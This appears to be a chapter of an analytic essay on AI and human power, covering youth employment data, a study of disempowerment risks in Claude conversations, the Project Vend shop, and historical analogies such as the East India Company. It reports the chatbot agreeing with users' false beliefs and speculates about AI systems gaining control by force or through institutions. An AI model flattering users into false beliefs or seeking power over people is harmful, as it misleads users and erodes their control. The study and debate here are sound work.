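### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is already taking work from people, the clearest signs should be in jobs made up of tasks that AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for these signs in records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

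Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

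Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Base pay hardly changed, and there was no widespread loss of jobs. In the group most exposed to AI, employment across all ages still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. Young people also found more work in less exposed jobs, so their total employment fell by only about 2 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of people's requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young people fell in the first group but not in the second, which looks like AI replacing workers.

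The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap, and there are good reasons for caution. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else is hurting educated young workers, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge taught in college, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data, which contain more large firms, but only 2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

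The economist David Deming points to remote work, rather than AI, to explain the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he argues that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. The same article describes a New York Fed analysis that found that firms are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in recent graduates' unemployment. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that graduates had been losing ground for years by September 2023, when fewer than 4 percent of firms reported using AI.

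Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that jobs exposed to AI were already in relative decline, but they interpret the timing differently. These jobs boomed during the pandemic and had returned to about their earlier position by late 2022. If employers had only been undoing the boom, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points. Adjusting for remote work narrows the 18-point gap only to 15 points, and a gap also appears among jobs that people cannot do from home. Other researchers used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls and found that remote work explains much more.

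Unemployment has also risen among young people who did not go to college, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. In *Class of 2026* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute takes this as a sign that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. This is a good argument against blaming AI for youth unemployment in general, but a weaker one against the possibility that AI is also having a smaller effect on hiring in exposed occupations.

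If AI did cause some of the gap, the loss to young applicants was a transfer to their would-be employers, who saved the wages, or to customers, if the employers passed the savings on. The payroll data cannot show who received the money or whether the applicants will catch up later. They are also weak evidence about the long-run models in which wages collapse, because in those models AI replaces far more of people's work than it does now.

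### Who decides in a conversation

People can also lose influence over their own choices without losing a job or any money. *Who's in Charge?* looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic when the study came out, and the other two had also worked on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper.

Researchers did not read the conversations themselves. One AI model filtered out those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks:

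- The user might come to believe something false, for example because the chatbot agreed that the government was spying on them.
- The user might let the chatbot make moral judgments for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user might hand over personal decisions and actions, for example by sending a partner messages that the chatbot had written word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still produce 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

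Most of these figures describe what could happen, but the study also looked for signs that it had happened. In about one conversation in 2,000, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about one in 5,500, the user seemed to have acted in a way that did not fit their values. Some users sent a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret something often don't go back and tell the chatbot.

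Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, except when they already regretted what they had done. A company that trained its models only on such ratings could end up encouraging the risky behaviour. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings, or because users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

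The ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. All the conversations were with one company's chatbot, and the researchers could not follow users across conversations.

Even perfect ratings would not measure power in Dahl's sense. If an islander sends her brother an angry message that a chatbot drafted, the chatbot had power over her only to the extent that she would otherwise have been less likely to send it, and nobody knows what she would have done. In the most common pattern, users brought a belief to the chatbot and it agreed with them, so they may have had as much influence over the conversation as it did. Also, under the study's definition, losing a skill is not disempowerment if people can still see the world accurately and act on their values. The island's prime minister, who signs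 whatever her excellent adviser suggests, would therefore count as empowered until the advice went wrong.

These users lost control without any power passing to the chatbot. Someone who ends a friendship because of a false suspicion, for example, is worse off, but no AI system benefits. This loss would not show up in any count of who owns what.

### A shop run by Claude

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it made so many mistakes that Anthropic concluded "we would not hire Claudius". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

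By Dahl's measure, these customers had a great deal of power over the AI system, since they got it to do what it otherwise would not have done. Selling the cubes cheaply also transferred value from Anthropic to its staff.

In a second phase, Anthropic used stronger models, gave Claudius better software and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that money-losing weeks became rare. The Decoder notes that Claudius still ran into legal problems and that people could still manipulate it.

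Claudius's profitable sales to willing buyers are the simplest case of mutual gain among these observations, and they are what critics such as Barnett would expect. But Claudius traded because Anthropic had told it to run a shop. It had no realistic way to take its customers' money by force, and the profits belonged to Anthropic. The sales therefore show that an AI system can trade, but not that it would keep trading if it could gain more by force.

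## Historical comparisons

The shop that Claude ran could only trade. People on both sides of the dispute use comparisons from history and nature, most often horses and ants, to judge what happens when one party can take from another or slowly becomes able to. Two other comparisons fit the dispute more closely. The English East India Company began as a trader and became a ruler, while during East Asia's growth since 1960, countries on both sides of a growing trade became richer.

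### Horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would reduce the role of human workers as they had reduced that of horses. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) points out that horses had seemed safe from replacement for decades. Railways replaced stagecoaches, yet the number of horses kept growing, partly because horses carried goods to and from the stations.

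The table shows the number of horses and mules on American farms. Most figures are census counts from USDA's *Horses and Mules*, and those for 1915 and 1960 are from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007).

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 |
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

The number grew sixfold in 75 years and then fell by 88 percent in 45 years. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) gives a higher figure for 1920, 27.3 million, which probably includes horses in cities.

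The number of horses and mules on farms fell slowly at first. Figures in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) imply a decline of about 3 percent a year between 1920 and 1940, 6 percent a year in the 1940s and 10 percent a year from 1950 to 1958. In 1940 there was still only one tractor for every four farms. But tractors worked faster, and a 1943 study in the South found that on some jobs they cut operating costs per acre by up to half compared with mules. Farmers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco kept their animals longest because they could not afford a tractor.

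Farmers kept horses only while the horses' work was worth more than their food and care. Horses owned nothing and could not bargain. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and farmers could use that land for something else once they had tractors. If the horses had owned the land, they could have rented it out and bought feed with the rent.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee count ownership among several important differences between horses and people. People own capital, and where they can vote, they can vote for a share of what other people's machines earn. Alaskans voted two to one to set up a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue, and in 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884. People can also revolt, but votes and revolts may have less effect once a government no longer needs its citizens' work, and the poorer half of the population usually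 owns about 5 percent of all wealth or less. The comparison with horses is therefore closest for workers who own nothing and have little influence over their government.

Albrecht argues that demand for human labour could disappear only if no spending paid for human work at any stage of production. Suppose 15 percent of spending still went to things like elder care and live performance, and workers received 30 percent of that money. Labour would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percent of all income. Since about 60 percent of American output now goes to labour, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold for total wages to match today's. Albrecht's 15 percent also depends on who is spending, because an AI-run firm may have no use for live performance.

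Zero human jobs is also a stricter standard than what happened to horses. Three million horses were left in 1960, so people could suffer an equally large loss and still have some jobs. Horses had also moved from coaches to railway stations, and they ran out of new jobs only when engines could do nearly all of their old ones. This counts against Albrecht's further claim that horses, unlike people, had no other kind of work to move to.

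The number of horses later recovered because people enjoy riding them. An industry survey put it at 9.2 million in 2003. Kilby considers this survey more complete than two others, which found 5.1 million in 2001 and 3.75 million in 2002. An AI system that was fond of people might likewise keep many of them after it no longer needed their work. But owners still decided how many horses there would be and how they would live.

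### Ants and mutualism

When someone suggests that powerful AI systems might trade with people, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this reply is wrong about why they don't. Ants could clean pipes, dig tunnels or chase other insects off crops, and people can't get this work by killing them. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that a colony would work for about $5 a day in sugar. She estimates it could carry off 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to clean the floor of a small cafeteria.

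Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they cannot explain an offer to them, and ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Since AI systems and people can talk to each other, she thinks the comparison between people and ants fails. She accepts that AI systems may eventually have every skill people have, and that people could then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to people. But even someone without useful skills can agree to move out of the way.

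Communication makes trade possible, but it does not stop the stronger side from taking what it wants. People can communicate with dogs and horses well enough to train them, yet they own these animals and breed them to be more obedient. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and took their labour anyway. Grace is right that killing ants would not get any pipes cleaned, but people have often forced others to work by threatening violence.

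A promise to move away is also worth less than it seems. Suppose an exterminator charges $50 to clear a house of ants, and the ants would leave for $2 worth of honey. Both sides would do better with that deal than with poisoning. But if the ants believe the owner will poison them, the owner can order them out and keep the honey. Either way, the ants are worse off than if nobody had built a house on their nest.

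Biologists call a relationship between two species that benefits both *mutualism*. The species do not need to talk to each other, and some can penalize a partner that stops contributing. Soybeans, for example, feed sugar to bacteria in their roots and get usable nitrogen in return. When biologists stopped some of the bacteria from supplying nitrogen, the plants reduced the oxygen supply to that part of the root, and those bacteria grew less well.

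Mutualism can weaken when one partner no longer needs the other. In Kenya, some acacia trees provide nectar and hollow thorns for ants, which drive away browsing animals. After ecologists fenced elephants and giraffes away from some of these trees for ten years, the trees produced less nectar and fewer hollow thorns. Similarly, people who protect an AI system from a danger might get less in return once the danger has passed.

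A partner can also benefit without being independent. Leafcutter ants, which Grace mentions, grow a fungus for food. The fungus no longer makes spores, so it relies on the ants to spread it. The fungus is plentiful and both species gain, but it could not survive a change in the ants' habits.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company received its charter from Elizabeth I in 1600, and for most of the next 150 years it traded in India only with the permission of local rulers, above all the Mughal emperors. It bought cotton and silk cloth and paid mostly in silver, so the trade benefited Indian weavers, merchants and bankers as well as the company's shareholders. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire and lost, and it had to apologize and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees before it could trade normally again.

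The Mughal Empire began to break up after 1707, and Bengal, one of its richest provinces, became almost independent. In 1717 the emperor exempted the East India Company from customs duties there in exchange for 3,000 rupees a year. Company employees abused this exemption to avoid tax on their private trade, which angered Bengal's rulers, the nawabs. Meanwhile, wars against the French in southern India gave the Company a reason to train thousands of Indian soldiers.

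In 1756 the nawab of Bengal captured the East India Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it, and in June 1757 he defeated the nawab at Plassey with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000. Clive's troops were better drilled and kept their gunpowder dry in a rainstorm. But he also had a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who held back his large force in return for the throne. Bengal's leading bankers, who had done business with the Company for years, supported the plot.

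Trade helped to pay for the Company's rise to power in four stages:

1. Profits from trade, and loans that the Company could get because it was a reliable trader, paid for forts and soldiers.
2. After Plassey, Mir Jafar promised more than 17 million rupees to the Company and the residents of Calcutta. Clive personally received about £234,000.
3. The Company won another battle in 1764, and in 1765 the emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year.
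4. The taxes paid for a larger army, which had nearly 200,000 men by the early 1800s, and for much of the cloth that the Company had once bought with silver.

In the last stage, the Company still paid weavers, but with money it had collected in taxes. If a foreign merchant brings 100 silver coins to an island and buys cloth with them, the island gains 100 coins in exchange for the cloth, but if he first collects those coins from the island in tax, it gives up the cloth for nothing. In 1769 and 1770 a famine killed between one and ten million people in Bengal, depending on the estimate, and the Company kept collecting taxes.

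Bengal's rulers could bargain, and their subjects owned valuable land and workshops. The rulers lost control because the East India Company grew stronger while their own strength became divided, and no outside authority could hold the Company to the old terms. Such shifts in power make bargains hard to keep. In 1686 the Company had been too weak to take what it wanted, so decades of peaceful trade were little evidence of how it would behave once it was stronger.

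An AI-run firm could follow some of the East India Company's steps to power. It could use honest profits to buy equipment and influence, and find people who expected to gain by helping it. But the Company's charter allowed it to keep soldiers and make war, which governments now allow few, if any, ordinary firms to do. Its rise also depended on human greed. Officers in India made private fortunes from wars that the directors in London often opposed because of the expense. The Company therefore gained an empire without a long-standing plan to conquer one, and a group of AI systems might also gain control through many separate decisions.

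The British Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. But this only moved power from a British company to the British state, and Indians did not regain their independence until 1947. Similarly, if a government took control of a dangerous AI firm, it might not return the power the firm had taken from ordinary people.

### East Asia since 1960

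Trade had a much better outcome in East Asia. Factories in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and later in China, sold goods to richer countries and used the earnings to buy machines and materials. Buyers abroad got cheaper clothes, cars and electronics. The growth that followed also came from schooling, high investment and government policy. The figures below are approximate, with incomes adjusted for inflation and shares calculated at market exchange rates.

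| | Income per person in 2023, as a multiple of 1960 | Share of world output, 1960 | Share of world output, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 40% | 26% |
| Japan | 6 | 3% | 4% |
| South Korea | over 30 | under 1% | 2% |
| China | 50 | 4% | 17% |

Americans' incomes roughly tripled while their country's share of world output fell by about a third. Their *absolute power* grew, but their *relative power* shrank. The same would happen to people if their power grew more slowly than that of AI systems.

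The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. The losses were concentrated in towns that made furniture, toys and similar goods, and many had still not recovered a decade later. Government benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income. A country can therefore gain from trade while some of its people become poorer, unless the winners compensate them.

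Political scientists have long argued about whether a country should worry when its partner gains more than it does. In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued that states do worry, because a partner may later use its extra strength against them. He expressed this as

value of a deal = own gain − *k* × (partner's gain − own gain)

where *k* measures how much a state minds falling behind. Suppose a deal would bring the people of an island 10 units and an AI-run firm 30. If *k* is 0, the deal is worth 10 to the islanders. If *k* is 0.5, it is worth 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, and with any higher *k* they should refuse it, although they would be richer if they accepted.

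In one of two 1991 replies to Grieco, Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter much less when there are many states, because a state that refuses a deal with one partner falls behind the others that accept. If another island is willing to trade with the AI-run firm, the first island gains little safety by refusing. His argument is reassuring about rivalry between islands but not about AI, because every island might accept for the same reason, and the firm would then grow even faster.

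Robert Powell, whose work on war also bears on bargaining with AI systems, argued that states care about relative gains when they could use those gains to win a war with acceptable losses. On this view, *k* depends on the situation as well as on how suspicious a state is. The islanders could ignore the firm's larger profits only if the firm could never turn them into control over the port or the courts.

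American policy towards China fits Powell's argument fairly well. The United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, when China was much weaker. In 2022 it restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, largely because of their military uses, and accepted that its own chip companies would lose sales.

The United States could safely lose part of its share of world output because it kept its own government, courts and armed forces, including nuclear weapons. Growth in South Korea or China didn't give Koreans or Chinese control of those institutions, but AI systems may work inside the institutions that people would need to defend themselves. If AI systems ran the army and drafted the laws, people might have no independent way to protect themselves as their share of output declined.

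### The four cases compared

The table compares whoever was in the position that people would occupy.

| | Could they bargain? | What did they own? | How large was the gap in power? | Who could enforce a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | No | Nothing | Very large throughout | Nobody |
| Ants | No | Nothing that people recognize | Very large throughout | Nobody |
| Bengal | Yes | Land, workshops and a treasury | In their favour at first, then against them | The Mughal emperor, until he lost his power |
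| United States | Yes | Most of their own economy | In their favour, but shrinking | Their own armed forces, along with trade rules |

People today are in a position much more like that of Bengal in 1700 or the United States in 1960 than that of horses or ants, because they can bargain and they own nearly everything. But Bengal's example shows that these advantages are not enough if the other side becomes much stronger and nobody else can enforce agreements. If people also lost their property, or if AI systems could replace everything they sold, their position would be closer to that of horses.

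These four cases do not show how likely each outcome is. None of them involves people doing badly alongside powerful AI, and a writer could have chosen four conquests to alarm readers or four trading partnerships to reassure them. Lasting partnerships are also easier to find in nature than failed ones, because species that people or other animals wiped out are no longer there to count.

Counting more cases helps only if the selection is fair. The political scientist Graham Allison listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. Critics disputed which cases belonged on the list, and a few changes would noticeably alter the 75 percent rate. It would be fairer to set the rules for including cases before looking at how any case ended. Even then, every rising power on the list would be made up of people, who need food, take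 years to train and cannot copy themselves.
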